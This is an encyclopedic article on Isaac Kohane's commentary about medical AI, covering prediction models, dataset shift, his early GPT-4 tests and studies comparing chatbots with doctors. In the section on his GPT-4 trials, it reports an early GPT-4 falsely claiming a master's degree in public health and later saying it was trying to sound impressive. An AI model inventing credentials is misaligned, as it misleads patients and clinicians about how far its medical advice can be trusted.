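# Isaac Kohane's social media commentary on medical AI (@zakkohane)

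## Isaac Kohane, his account and the record of his posts

Isaac "Zak" Kohane is a paediatric endocrinologist (a specialist in children's hormonal disorders) and computer scientist at Harvard Medical School. He chairs its Department of Biomedical Informatics, which applies computing to medical and biological data, from hospital records to genomes. He is also editor-in-chief of *NEJM AI*, a journal on artificial intelligence in medicine from the publisher of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He posts on X, formerly Twitter, as @zakkohane, and his public commentary since 2021 deals with what medical AI can do, how to find that out, and whose interests it serves. In that time the field moved from programs that predict a single outcome to chatbots that can discuss any illness, and Kohane took part as an author, an editor and an early tester.

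### Career

Kohane has worked on medical AI since the 1980s. In *One Med-AI Won't Fit All* (about Digital Health, 2026), an interview with the journalist Artur Olesch, he recalled going to medical school and finding that medicine was much more of an art than the science he had expected. He turned to a doctorate in computer science under Peter Szolovits of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who was building AI for clinical use. Szolovits, who felt that physicians gave him little respect, advised Kohane to finish his clinical training for credibility. Kohane did so as funding and enthusiasm for AI were declining. In *The AI Revolution in Medicine with Dr. Isaac Kohane*, a spring 2023 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he blamed that "AI winter" on the period's overstated promises.

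He received his MD and PhD from Boston University in 1987 and joined the Harvard faculty in 1992, according to Harvard Medical School's *Isaac Kohane, MD, PhD*. The department he chairs dates from July 2015. His AI projects go back to the 1990s, and Kempner Institute's *Isaac Kohane* lists among them controlling ventilators automatically, monitoring children's growth, detecting domestic abuse and diagnosing autism. The work most relevant to what he later said about chatbots is with the Undiagnosed Diseases Network, a group of American hospitals that takes on patients whom other doctors could not diagnose. As of 2023 he led its coordinating centre. By his account on the podcast, the network finds an answer in about 34% of cases. It gave him very hard cases on which to try a new system.

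The *New England Journal of Medicine* first asked Kohane to start an AI journal around 2019, and he declined. He told Olesch that research in the field was then good enough to interest AI researchers but not practising physicians. He later changed his mind. According to Harvard Medical School's *Isaac Kohane will lead journal's foray to illuminate pressing questions*, the journal aims to publish rigorous evidence on clinical AI that doctors and regulators can use. On the podcast, Kohane called this "clinical-grade validation".

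Kohane told Olesch that the first issue of NEJM AI came out in January 2023. The journal's X account described the journal as "coming soon" in February 2023 and announced the first issue on 11 December that year. The posts were written at the time, while the interview took place three years later, so December is almost certainly right.

### Interests a reader should know

Much of Kohane's commentary since 2023 concerns large language models (LLMs), AI systems that learn from large amounts of text and then answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language. His interest began with GPT-4, which he used months before OpenAI released it to the public in March 2023. Peter Lee, the head of research at Microsoft, OpenAI's main backer, contacted him in October 2022. Kohane said on the podcast that Lee needed clearance from the top of Microsoft before he could talk, and that he himself had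 to promise to tell nobody. He then ran hundreds of medical scenarios through the model. He was astonished at first, but had reservations.

The outcome was a book, *The AI Revolution in Medicine* (2023), by Lee, the journalist Carey Goldberg and colleagues, with Kohane as the third main author. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote the foreword, and the cover carries praise from Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder.

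The three authors discussed this awkwardness in a 2023 talk, and Countway Library, Harvard's medical library, has a transcript. Lee said the project's real instigators were Altman and Kevin Scott, a Microsoft executive, who wanted to understand what the model would mean for healthcare. He also said that Microsoft's publicity staff hated the idea of the book, and that he had worried readers would take it for a sales pitch. Bringing in a journalist was partly an answer to that worry. Goldberg added that Microsoft had no editorial control. This is believable, and the book does dwell on the model's errors, but the assurance comes from the authors. Early access is a favour even without conditions on the text. It also meant that for some months hardly anyone outside the two companies could check what Kohane was seeing.

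On 30 March 2023 the *New England Journal of Medicine* opened a review series on AI in medicine, with Kohane as one of two guest editors. The same issue carried *Benefits, Limits, and Risks of GPT-4 as an AI Chatbot for Medicine*, a report by Lee, Bubeck and Petro (2023). Lee and Sébastien Bubeck were then collaborating with Kohane on the book. The printed page lists the guest editors but doesn't make clear who handled the manuscript.

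His commercial ties are harder to establish. Flare Capital Partners' *Isaac (Zak) Kohane, MD, PhD*, a profile published by a venture capital firm that invests in health technology, gives his Harvard post but no role at the firm. Zonebourse's *Isaac Kohane*, a page on a financial-data site, lists him as an adviser to Flare, a board member of the device company Canary Medical, and a director of the health-data company Inovalon from 2019 to 2021. The page also lists him as chair of his department since 2008, seven years before the department existed, so its entries need confirming. Harvard Medical School's *Health leader Bill Geary joins DBMI advisory council* announced that a co-founder of Flare had joined the council that advises Kohane on running the department. These ties are a reason to ask whether he has a stake in the kind of product he is assessing, though they don't show that money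 shaped any particular opinion of his.

### The account on X

Two pages link the handle @zakkohane to him. The podcast's show notes give it beside his first name, and the department's X account, DBMI at Harvard Med, has "Chair @zakkohane" in its description. The newer version of his university biography, Harvard Medical School's *Zak Kohane*, lists no social media accounts.

No public page shows when he joined or how many followers he has. The department's account dates from June 2014 and has 7,480 followers, figures easily mistaken for his. He was on the platform by 8 November 2018, when the department tagged him in a post about a large gift to the medical school. *NEJM AI* also has an account on Bluesky, a rival network, but whether Kohane has one there or on LinkedIn is unconfirmed. Flare Capital's profile lists no addresses under its "Socials" heading.

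X is difficult to study because it shows very little to anyone who has not logged in. A logged-out copy of the department's profile made in 2026 contains 14 of its 2,397 posts, not in date order, the newest from December 2023. The equivalent copy for *NEJM AI* has 14 of 1,595. Nobody outside the company can say how X picks them. Replies are missing altogether, which is a serious loss in Kohane's case because an argument on X takes place mostly in the replies.

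Some posts also survive as unrolled threads, which are copies of a writer's linked series of posts that an outside service gathers on one page at a reader's request. These copies remain readable without an account and appear in ordinary search engines. They can be incomplete, and they exist only if somebody requested them, so threads that pleased or annoyed people are more likely to be preserved.

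The only publicly available posts found for Kohane are in one unrolled thread from 2021 about a study of cancer survival, and that thread is probably, but not certainly, his. One thread is not enough to establish how often he posts, what he usually posts about or how he treats people who disagree with him.

### What each kind of source can show

Evidence about his commentary therefore comes from three kinds of source: his own posts, other people's posts that involve him, and his papers, talks and interviews. Only his own posts show his quick public reactions to new studies, in his words and at the length he chose. A single thread can show how he reasoned on a particular day, but not that he usually reasoned that way.

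Posts about Kohane by others are more plentiful than his own, but they reveal less about his views. Of the 14 visible posts from his department, four tag him. They concern the gift, a 2020 award from the American Medical Informatics Association, a seminar on generative AI that he hosted in September 2023, and the launch of *NEJM AI*. Such posts are good evidence for dates and for whom he associates with, but almost none for his opinions. The journal's posts are a little more informative, because an editor-in-chief has a large say in what his journal prints. In November 2024 its account promoted "We Need More Randomized Clinical Trials of AI", an editorial by David Ouyang and Joseph Hogan. The journal's decision to publish it suggests that Kohane took the argument seriously, but that doesn't make it a statement of his own view.

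Most of the substance comes from Kohane's papers, talks and interviews, where he gives reasons and examples and interviewers sometimes push back. These sources have their own distortions. The Harvard Gazette's latest interview with him, *The bulk of the benefit and the threat is actually humans* (Boles, 2026), carries a note saying it was edited for clarity and length. A talk may survive only in a reporter's retelling, like the one he gave at a Boston hospital group, which is described in Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions—But For Whom?* (2025). In the podcast series *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, the host who asks him about the book is Lee, his co-author. A paper with several authors commits Kohane to its conclusions but doesn't show which sentences are his. His considered answers in interviews also don't show what he would have posted the same day.

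The talks include one example of how he uses the platform. At Countway Library, he told the audience that doctors were already using GPT models to write letters asking insurers to approve treatments, and said he knew this partly from people's tweets. In the spring of 2023, there was little published research on the practice, and X was one of the few places to find evidence of it.

### Benchmarks and trials

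Many disputes about medical AI depend on the difference between two ways of testing it. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of questions or cases with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems with each other or with people. In *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems*, Nori, King and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on several standard question sets and two sets of official practice materials for the United States Medical Licensing Examination, the three-step examination that American doctors must pass. All five authors worked at Microsoft or OpenAI. Such a test is cheap and repeatable, and it yields a percentage of right answers.

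A clinical trial measures what happens to patients. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly choose which patients, doctors or hospitals get the tool, then compare deaths, missed diagnoses or days in hospital between those with it and those without. Because random assignment makes the groups alike at the start, a large enough difference at the end can be attributed to the tool. A model can do very well on a benchmark and change nothing in a trial, for instance because doctors ignore its advice or would have reached the same diagnosis an hour later anyway.

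Headlines often present the first kind of result as the second. In 2026 newspapers reported that AI had beaten emergency doctors, based on a study in *Science* that used real patients' charts. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, a post in the newsletter You Can Know Things, objected that the comparison relied on two physicians, neither of them an emergency doctor, and that listing likely diagnoses from a chart isn't really what emergency doctors do.

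The scoring can also be in doubt. Physicians helped write the questions for HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark, and LLMs mark the answers. In a news report reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026), Peter Bonis of the medical publisher Wolters Kluwer Health complained that such markers "tend to reward family resemblance", meaning answers that look like their own. Bonis sells a competing product, so his motive calls for caution, but anyone could test his objection by having doctors mark the same answers. If the questions are public, a model's training text may also include them and their answers.

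Kohane was unhappy with both methods of evaluating GPT-4. He said on the podcast that examinations are designed for humans, so they do not test the ordinary common sense that a doctor who passes also has. He gave the example of a cancer patient with a wedding to attend in six months, who may prefer a better chance of being well that day to a better chance of an extra year of life. A high score does not ensure that the model would ask about such preferences.

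Kohane thinks trials suit narrow tools, such as a program that looks for eye disease in photographs of the retina. A conversation with GPT-4 might start with a cough and lead to any area of medicine, so a fair trial would have to cover all diseases and perhaps hundreds of thousands of patients. The model also kept changing. He said the GPT-4 he was using in April 2023 was not the one he had used the previous October.

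His interviewer, Nathan Labenz, was not convinced, and asked why researchers couldn't give the model to one population, withhold it from another, and compare their health after a few years. Kohane replied that patients and doctors in the second group would use it anyway, and that any difference might come from the hospitals. Neither objection rules out such a trial. If researchers assign many hospitals at random, the differences between them tend to even out, and use of the model in the comparison group would normally shrink a real benefit, not create a false one. The changing model is the harder problem, because a trial takes years and its result may apply to a system that hospitals have already replaced.

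Another reason for Kohane's doubt came from the older kind of AI. Early in 2020, researchers built models to predict which patients would die of COVID-19. Kohane said the same sort of model performed completely differently in hospitals a few hundred miles apart because the patients were different.

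## 2021: Threads on prediction models in medicine

The thread about cancer survival concerns a model of the same general kind as the COVID-19 predictors, a program that uses facts from a patient's record to estimate the chance of one outcome. The unrolled copy lacks the author's name and the third and fourth posts. The thread dates from about 8 July 2021, based on the posting time that X encodes in each post's identification number. Kohane's authorship of the thread is inferred from its link to a report on precision medicine (fitting treatment to the individual patient). Harvard Medical School lists him as a co-author of the Institute of Medicine's report on that subject, but other people could have linked to it too.

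The study under discussion is easier to identify, because the patients' ethnic make-up and all three hazard ratios in the thread match those in *Performance of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Electronic Health Record Data* (Yuan, Cai and colleagues, 2021), which *JAMA Network Open* had published on 7 July. The paper's affiliations include Kohane's own department, which might explain how he came to read it within a day and is a reason not to treat him as wholly detached.

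### The lung cancer study

Yuan and colleagues wanted to know whether ordinary hospital records are good enough for cancer research. They began with 76,643 patients at two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, whose records contained at least one diagnosis code for lung cancer. Such a code is weak evidence, since two reviewers who read the charts of 200 of these patients found that only 142 definitely had the disease. The team used those charts to train an algorithm to recognise real cases, and it identified 42,069. Removing patients with an earlier lung cancer or less than two weeks of follow-up left 35,375.

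Software then searched the doctors' notes for facts missing from the structured records, such as the stage of the cancer. The team could compare the results for 5,189 patients with the same facts collected separately in a research database. The stage differed between the two sources in 18% of cases, often by a single stage.

The survival model covers a smaller group of 11,724 patients with non-small cell lung cancer, the most common form of lung cancer, who were diagnosed between 2000 and 2015 and had routine blood tests within 60 days of diagnosis. The team built the model on a random 8,793 of them and tested it on the other 2,931. It uses 15 facts about each patient, including age, sex, smoking, cancer stage, body mass index and nine blood measurements.

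### What the hazard ratios mean

The thread includes a hazard ratio of 0.66 for patients with more than 3.5 grams per decilitre of albumin, a protein that the liver makes. This means that, at any given moment, these patients died at 66% of the rate of patients at or below 3.5, with the model's other factors held equal.

Turning this into a chance of survival takes one more step. If the death rate is 0.66 times as high throughout, the chance of surviving to any date is the comparison group's chance raised to the power 0.66:

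survival with higher albumin = (survival in the comparison group)^0.66

If half of the comparison group is alive at some date, about 63% of the higher-albumin group is alive then, because 0.5 to the power 0.66 is 0.63. Deaths fall from 50 to 37 in every hundred, a cut of about a quarter, although 0.66 looks like a cut of a third. In a healthier group, the same ratio raises survival less, from 90% to 93%. This doesn't show that giving patients albumin would help them. A low level is often a sign of poor nutrition or inflammation, so albumin would predict survival in the model whether or not it affects survival itself.

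The ratios in the thread come from the patients the team used to build the model. The albumin result held up among the test patients, at 0.59, but the result for underweight patients did not. Their ratio was 1.28 in the first group, which would turn 50% survival into 41%, but 0.94 in the test group, with a margin of error from 0.65 to 1.35. The test group probably contained too few underweight patients to show whether they died at a higher rate, but someone who read only the thread could have taken the higher rate as established.

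### An AUROC above 0.8, and why it was not enough

The thread's writer thought the model's overall accuracy was impressive. Its AUROC was about 0.83, meaning that if one patient was picked at random from those who died within a year of diagnosis and another from those still alive, the model gave the higher risk to the patient who died about 83% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

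A fairer comparison is with a basic model that Yuan and colleagues also tested, which used only age, sex, stage and cell type, facts any cancer specialist already knows. It ordered about 77 pairs in 100 correctly. For survival to five years, the full model scored 81 and the basic model 78. The blood tests and other additions improved accuracy by more than chance would explain, but most of the accuracy came from those four facts.

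Kohane did not think this was good enough to replace the control arms of trials. Patients in a control arm get the existing treatment, for comparison with the new one. If a model could predict how those patients would have fared, every volunteer could have the new drug and trials could be smaller. An AUROC can't justify that use because it measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving all of an accurate model's predicted risks of death would leave its AUROC unchanged but make a useless drug look harmful.

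This model did better than that on the test patients, whose actual survival generally fell within the predicted range. But a trial would need accurate predictions for its own patients under current treatment. Only about 1.4% of the full cohort had received immunotherapy, which has since become standard for many lung cancers. A model built on patients from 2000 to 2015 would probably overestimate deaths in a present-day control arm, making the new drug look more effective than it is.

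The writer also wanted the model tested in other health systems and in a prospective trial, which enrols patients before their outcomes are known. The test patients came from the same hospitals as the other patients, so their results can't show how well the model would work elsewhere. Yuan and colleagues conceded this and called for validation in other populations. Such calls are now common. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a review of the field, treats reliability across settings and benefit to care as the key questions, ahead of accuracy alone.

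The writer also pointed out that 2.9% of the full cohort of 35,375 patients was Black and 2.4% Asian. If those shares hold for the smaller test set, it had roughly 85 Black and 70 Asian patients, too few to show with any confidence whether the model is less accurate for either group.

### Dataset shift

A week later Kohane co-signed a letter to the *New England Journal of Medicine* about a more general version of the same worry. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), which he signed with Finlayson, Subbaswamy and five others, warned doctors about dataset shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, which can make the model less accurate. Samuel Finlayson, then at Harvard Medical School, presented the letter in his own thread that month, sorting the causes into technology, population and behaviour. Kohane signed the letter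 but not the thread, so the thread is evidence only of Finlayson's views.

Its main example is a hospital alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The records company Epic made the alert, and the University of Michigan's hospital used it. The alert relied partly on the link between fever and bacterial infection. In April 2020, COVID-19 filled the hospital with patients whose fevers came from a virus. False alarms multiplied, and the committee in charge of the hospital's AI switched the alert off.

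Most cases are less obvious. The letter's appendix, *Supplement to "The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence"*, gives an intensive care example of a change in technology. A model for predicting deaths suddenly got worse when the hospital replaced its data-management software, because the new program recorded identical measurements slightly differently. As an example of a change in population, the appendix cites a model of rheumatoid arthritis built at a university hospital. At a public hospital serving poorer patients, the model's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.74, meaning that it wrongly ordered 26 out of 100 pairs of patients instead of 9.

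In the example of behaviour, the American government's health insurance programmes introduced new payment codes for sepsis. Recorded cases of severe sepsis nearly tripled almost immediately, and the recorded death rate fell. Hospitals were giving the label to people who were less ill, although the patients themselves had not changed. A model trained on the old label would have misjudged these cases.

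The letter's signatories wanted hospitals to set up committees to monitor their models, and to run each new model silently for a while before showing doctors its output. They also asked doctors to report when a model's output conflicted with their own judgement. That last request is hard to act on because a model is useful mainly when it detects something the doctor has missed, and at that moment a good warning and a malfunction look the same. Doctors could spot the Michigan failure because it was so large, but the committee's own statistics are a better safeguard against a slow decline in a model's performance.

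### Doctors' behaviour in the records

Kohane had an older explanation for why models often work poorly in new settings. Hospital records reflect what doctors did as well as the state of patients' bodies, and a model can learn from either. His favourite illustration is the white blood count, a routine test that helps detect infection. Timmerman Report's *AI in Healthcare* describes a seminar early in the pandemic period in which he noted that a patient with a normal count at 3 a.m. has a far worse outlook than one with an abnormal count at 3 p.m. A technology expert who had seen the data suggested that the cause was a daily rhythm in the body. Kohane said doctors see at once that nobody draws blood at 3 a.m. unless something is badly wrong.

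The figures come from Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), *Biases in electronic health record data*, where the hours are 4 a.m. and 4 p.m. They studied 669,452 patients at the same two Boston hospitals that later supplied the lung cancer cohort. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% were alive three years later, compared with 93.0% of those with an abnormally low count at 4 p.m. and 91.4% of those with a high count at that hour. For 118 (68%) of the 174 kinds of test that helped predict survival, the timing of the order predicted it better than the result did.

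Kohane's explanation in the seminar was too simple, at least as reported. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that results are ready for the doctors' rounds. A 4 a.m. test may therefore show only that the patient was hospitalized. Agniel and colleagues checked for this and found that the setting accounted for only part of the effect. Either way, the time of the test reflects how hospitals work, so the broader argument still holds.

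*Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, March 2021), with Kohane as senior author, tested how well a model could predict patient outcomes from doctors' actions alone. It used billing data from 42.9 million hospital stays, which show that a doctor ordered a heart test or a drug but not what the test found. Using the first day's charges and basic details such as age and type of admission, the model predicted death in hospital with an AUROC of 0.89. A well-known Google model with access to full records, including test results and notes, had reached 0.95. For readmission within 30 days, the scores were 0.71 and 0.77, respectively.

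Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues concluded that models with similar scores may be "looking over clinician's shoulders", turning a doctor's existing suspicion into a number. They described how this could mislead a doctor who suspects a dangerous condition and orders a test that comes back normal. The doctor relaxes, but the model still reports a high risk because it has learned that such orders precede deaths. The puzzled doctor may then order more tests than usual. The model would then have caused its own dataset shift, because its training data didn't include this pattern of care.

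The experiment doesn't prove that the Google model worked this way. Two models can reach similar scores in different ways, and these two used different patients and hospitals. A score of 0.89 also means 11 wrongly ordered pairs in 100, more than twice as many as the 5 at 0.95. The paper's wording is suitably cautious, but in Timmerman Report's account of the seminar, nearly all of the Google model's predictive power came from the pattern of tests and procedures, which is more than the evidence supports.

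The lung cancer study contains a small example of the same effect. Patients with no albumin result around the time of diagnosis had a hazard ratio of 0.48, better than the 0.66 for those with a high reading. The missing test can't itself have helped them, but doctors may have skipped it for patients who looked well, or some of these patients may have gone elsewhere for care and died without the Boston hospitals recording it. Yuan and colleagues knew that gaps in the records could be informative, and cited Kohane's 2018 paper on the point. But this clue wouldn't exist at a hospital that measures albumin in every patient.

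Kohane thought prediction models could be useful. At the seminar he described one that helped doctors wean premature babies from ventilators sooner, and another that found signs of domestic abuse in patients' histories. He refused to call either a success, because hospitals had never widely adopted them. He blamed a failure of leadership, beginning with his own, and advised students who wanted to do better to get a business degree.

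## 2023 and 2024: GPT-4 compared with the care patients get

By the spring of 2023 Kohane was stunned by GPT-4's clinical performance, which he called "better than many doctors I've observed" in his book with Lee and Goldberg. That remark became much better known than his rule, in the same book, that for the foreseeable future nobody should use GPT-4 in medical settings without direct human supervision.

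None of his posts from 2023 or 2024 has surfaced outside X, although he was on the platform every day. In *Medicine as a Knowledge Processing Discipline with Dr. Zak Kohane* (2024), an episode of his journal's podcast, NEJM AI Grand Rounds, he said his phone showed that he spent an hour and a half a day on X, and that it might have been three hours before he cut down. He justified the time by saying that language models were changing so fast that the only way to keep up was to read the preprints (papers released before peer review) that people mentioned there.

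### The newborn case

The case he described most often came from his years in training. A newborn's genitals were not clearly male or female, and the doctors could not feel any testes. Kohane described the baby to GPT-4 and asked what to do next. It proposed scans and then hormone tests. He typed in each result, and it diagnosed 11-hydroxylase deficiency. In this inherited condition, the adrenal glands lack an enzyme and produce too much male hormone, so a genetically female baby can look male. He said on The Cognitive Revolution that he would be surprised if one in 100 random doctors could have done the same.

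In the Countway Library talk, Kohane said that the early version of GPT-4 had disputed one of his points and, when he argued, had given a rare reason why it might be right. He accepted that the reason was possible but thought his own explanation more probable, and the model then agreed. He did not tell the audience what the point was, so it is hard to say whether this was an error. Such arguments disappeared from later versions, and he missed them and found those versions blander. He was therefore praising a somewhat different system from the one the public received.

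The model's response also included concerns about the parents and the child's part in later decisions. In *Welcome to the AI Irruption*, Shaywitz (2023), who lectures in Kohane's department, quotes him as saying that on the surface the model acted like one of the most sensitive doctors he had ever met, "but we have no guarantee that it is such". Kohane also distrusted warmth as a sign of quality in human doctors. On *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, he recalled learning in medical school that the most popular doctors are often very empathic but not necessarily the best.

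The case was hard, but Kohane made it easier for GPT-4. He knew the answer and supplied the results in order, and each one narrowed the possibilities. Most random doctors would fail because they would never handle such a baby alone and would call a specialist like Kohane. He also said that GPT-4 gives more intelligent answers to more intelligent questions. The answers a professor gets are therefore a poor guide to what a worried parent or a tired junior doctor would get.

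Two of his other tests differ in how well they rule out the possibility that GPT-4 was recalling a published answer. In one, he gave it his puzzle about white blood counts at night, and its top suggestion was the explanation he and his colleagues had published in 2018. The model may have learned it from their paper or from others that discussed it. In the other, he described a patient with an unusual form of a genetic disease, listed ten mutated genes and asked which was responsible. GPT-4 chose the gene that unpublished laboratory work had identified. This is better evidence of reasoning, though a random guess would be right one time in ten.

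Kohane also saw the model invent things. In one of his chapters, Lee describes asking an early version how it knew so much about metformin, a diabetes drug. It replied that it had a master's degree in public health. When Lee challenged this, it said it had been trying to sound impressive. A false drug dose might be harder to spot than a false degree.

### How the remark spread

The cardiologist Eric Topol quoted "better than many doctors" in a review of the book. The economics blog Marginal Revolution took the sentence from his review and used it in a post, *GPT-4 Does the Medical Rounds*, to answer critics who accepted that GPT-4 could pass the licensing examination but asked how it did in the real world. The post admitted that the review contained little more on the matter, and it did not include the rule about supervision. In April 2023 the blog recommended the book by Lee and colleagues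 "especially for the skeptics", this time quoting its claim that GPT-4 answered more than 90% of licensing questions correctly.

Kohane had compared his memories of doctors with his own trials of a chatbot, so his sentence wasn't a real-world result. On The Cognitive Revolution, Labenz asked him to reconcile the two statements. Kohane answered with the old joke that the person who graduates last in medical school is called "doctor". Half of all doctors are worse than the other half, he said, and GPT-4 could bring the bottom half much closer to the top. He still wanted a human involved because he doubted the model's common sense.

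The joke is true by definition, however small the gap between the two halves, but Kohane believed the gap was large. In the Countway Library talk, he said he worried most about the disparity between doctors within Harvard's own hospitals. A friend whose spouse was seriously ill had met one doctor who understood the whole plan and others who did not. If such differences are common, a tool that helped the weaker doctors would do a lot of good. Researchers soon tested something close to this claim.

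### "Compared with What?"

In October 2024 Kohane published *Compared with What? Measuring AI against the Health Care We Have* in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He later summarised it on *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*, and he also makes its argument in his interviews.

Kohane's comparison begins with the shortage of primary care doctors. He said that practices in Boston's biggest healthcare system were closed to new patients, and that even junior doctors at Massachusetts General Hospital could not find a primary care doctor. WBHM's *Your next primary care doctor could be online only* also reports a shortage, with about 17% of American adults lacking a primary care physician. It describes a privately insured woman near Boston who called ten practices. None was taking new patients, though a few offered an appointment in a year and a half or two years.

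While they wait for care, people send a chatbot a photograph of a rash and ask what it is, or ask how to tell whether they have flu. Kohane said this was happening in Britain and France too. Without the chatbot, these patients would use a search engine, ask a friend or do nothing. Kohane concludes that the fair comparison is with those alternatives, not with an ideal expert the patients won't see.

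He applied the same reasoning to staffing, telling Shaywitz in 2023 that a nurse practitioner or physician assistant with AI could generally offer better care than a typical primary care doctor without it. Timmerman Report's *Attia and Kohane Examine What It Takes to Drive AI* (2024) describes a discussion in which Attia expected AI to first change specialties that depend on images, such as radiology and dermatology. Kohane agreed with the order but thought it more urgent to ask how other clinicians could make up for the shortage of primary care doctors.

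Whether a chatbot seems worth using can depend on what it is compared with. Suppose a chatbot gives good advice 70 times in 100 and a specialist does so 90 times. The chatbot is worse than the specialist, but compared with no advice at all, it does more good than harm as long as an average bad answer does less than 2.3 times (70 divided by 30) as much harm as an average good answer does good. That seems likely for questions about diets but much less likely for chest pain, where false reassurance can kill. Kohane is right that the ideal expert is the wrong comparison for somebody on a waiting list, but accuracy alone is not enough to judge whether the chatbot is safe for that person. Its safety also depends on how much harm its mistakes do and whether people who use it stop looking for a doctor.

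Two of Kohane's own statements raise further difficulties. In 2023 he said that a chatbot with all its faults was much better than what patients had, so long as they eventually talked to a doctor. But the patients in his article, whose need he thinks is greatest, can't get a doctor, so that safeguard is weakest for them. He has also described what he calls an expert paradox, in which AI is easier to build for narrower specialties and hardest to build for primary care, which deals with the whole person. If so, the shortage is in the part of medicine where AI is least ready to help. Having a nurse practitioner use AI partly addresses both difficulties, because a trained human is still involved.

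Goldberg raised a third concern on the same podcast, that AI was probably widening inequality because better-connected people were the ones using it for their health. Kohane replied that the rich already had their own solution, and that Harvard professors he knew were paying at least $5,000 to $10,000 a year for private doctors. His example shows how unequal the present system is, but he didn't address her concern about who benefits from AI.

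### The boy with a tethered cord

Kohane's favourite example of a patient using AI well is the case of a boy named Alex, who had seen 17 doctors in three years for chronic pain. His mother, Courtney Hofmann, entered his MRI notes into ChatGPT line by line. According to Radiology Business' *After seeing 17 different doctors, boy with rare condition receives diagnosis*, she also entered that he would not sit cross-legged, which she took as a sign of a structural problem. ChatGPT suggested tethered cord syndrome, in which tissue holds the lower end of the spinal cord in place and stretches it as the child grows. Hofmann joined an online group of families with the condition and made an appointment with a neurosurgeon, Holly Gilmer, who confirmed the diagnosis and treated Alex. NEJM AI Grand Rounds' *Partners in Diagnosis* (2024) has an interview with both women.

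When Kohane told the story on NEJM AI Grand Rounds in January 2024, he mistakenly said the boy had trouble chewing, when the boy had been chewing on things. He concluded from the story that medical AI was no longer a theory or a promise. He said that in the 1980s he had listened to famous researchers describe what AI would do without understanding how it would ever happen.

A general chatbot, working from text a parent typed, made a correct diagnosis that many doctors had missed, and a surgeon who looked at the scans and the child agreed with it. This proves that such a success is possible, but one case can't show how often it happens. If 10,000 parents tried the same thing and the chatbot was right for 1% of them, there would be 100 such stories, and the other 9,900 families would have little reason to contact a journalist. Goldberg complained on *The AI Revolution in Medicine, Revisited*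 that she knew of no academic effort to collect patients' experiences, good and bad.

The comparison with 17 doctors is also less damning than it sounds, because ChatGPT had the MRI notes and the mother's three years of observations, and each doctor may have seen only part of that. Still, putting the parts together is a doctor's job, and nobody had done it, which fits Kohane's view of what is wrong with present care. The case also met his condition about supervision, since the mother took the suggestion to a surgeon instead of acting on it herself.

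### Studies with doctors

The most direct test of Kohane's hopes for weaker doctors, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh et al., 2024), came out in the same month as his article. The study randomly assigned 50 American doctors to work through written cases with either their usual reference sources or those sources plus GPT-4. Graders marked the reasoning as well as the final diagnosis. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that chance could easily explain. GPT-4 alone scored about 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

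These results support one of Kohane's claims, since GPT-4 did better than many doctors on written cases. They count against the other, because giving GPT-4 to doctors barely helped them, and he had expected the benefit to come from doctors and GPT-4 working together. The doctors may have ignored its advice when they disagreed with it, or may not have known how to present a case to it. The trial was too small to rule out a benefit of several points, and the weakest doctors could have improved even if the average barely changed. Written cases also favour the model, because somebody has already decided which facts matter, and finding those facts is much of the work on a ward.

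The 2026 *Science* study of emergency patients used a later OpenAI model, o1, in an early version from 2024. The researchers, from Harvard and Stanford, included the physician Adam Rodman, who had also worked on the GPT-4 trial. Using the records of 76 patients at a Boston hospital, they gave o1 and two senior doctors the same information at successive stages of care. At triage, when little is known, o1 gave the right diagnosis or a very close one for 67% of patients, compared with 55% and 50% for the doctors. By admission to the hospital, the figures were 82% for o1 and 79% and 70% for the doctors.

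The newsletter writer allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, considers this the strongest part of the paper but thinks it supports a different conclusion from the one in the headlines. The model's lead is greatest when information is scarce, because the scoring rewards a long list of possibilities, and it shrinks as more information becomes available. Like You Can Know Things, allenlimd notes that emergency doctors do not act on such a list alone. The critic also points out that five of the paper's six experiments compared o1 with doctors from earlier publications, the oldest from 2021. Those doctors may have had different instructions or less reason to try hard. This doesn't affect the emergency experiment, where the model and the doctors had the same records.

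Researchers at Mass General Brigham, the Boston hospital group, published a broader test in 2026, with 21 general-purpose models and 29 written cases. The models were much better at naming the final diagnosis once they had all the information than at listing the possibilities early. This result is in tension with o1's lead at triage but doesn't contradict it, because a model may produce a poor early list by a strict standard and still do better than two doctors with the same few facts. With only 29 cases, each is worth more than three percentage points if all count equally, so small differences between models mean little.

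Stronger models have come out since all three studies, so the accuracy figures underestimate what AI can now do. Doctors may still not benefit from these models, as they didn't from GPT-4, because a better model doesn't by itself make a doctor more willing to take its advice. All three studies compared AI with trained doctors or with an answer key. Kohane used a different standard, since his article was about patients who have no doctor and must describe their symptoms in their own words.

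### Whether patients are healthier

In 2026 Topol, whose review had helped to spread Kohane's remark three years earlier, considered whether language models had improved people's health. *Have LLMs improved patient outcomes?*, by Gary Marcus, reports Topol's conclusion that there was "very little evidence for LLMs benefiting patients or doctors for health outcomes", apart from help with administrative work. An editorial in *Nature Medicine* had pointed to a similar conclusion. Marcus, a frequent critic of language models, stressed that Topol is usually more optimistic about medical AI than he is. Topol still expects benefits, and in an essay of the same year he set out how AI could profoundly improve diagnosis, prevention and the relationship between doctor and patient (Topol, 2026).

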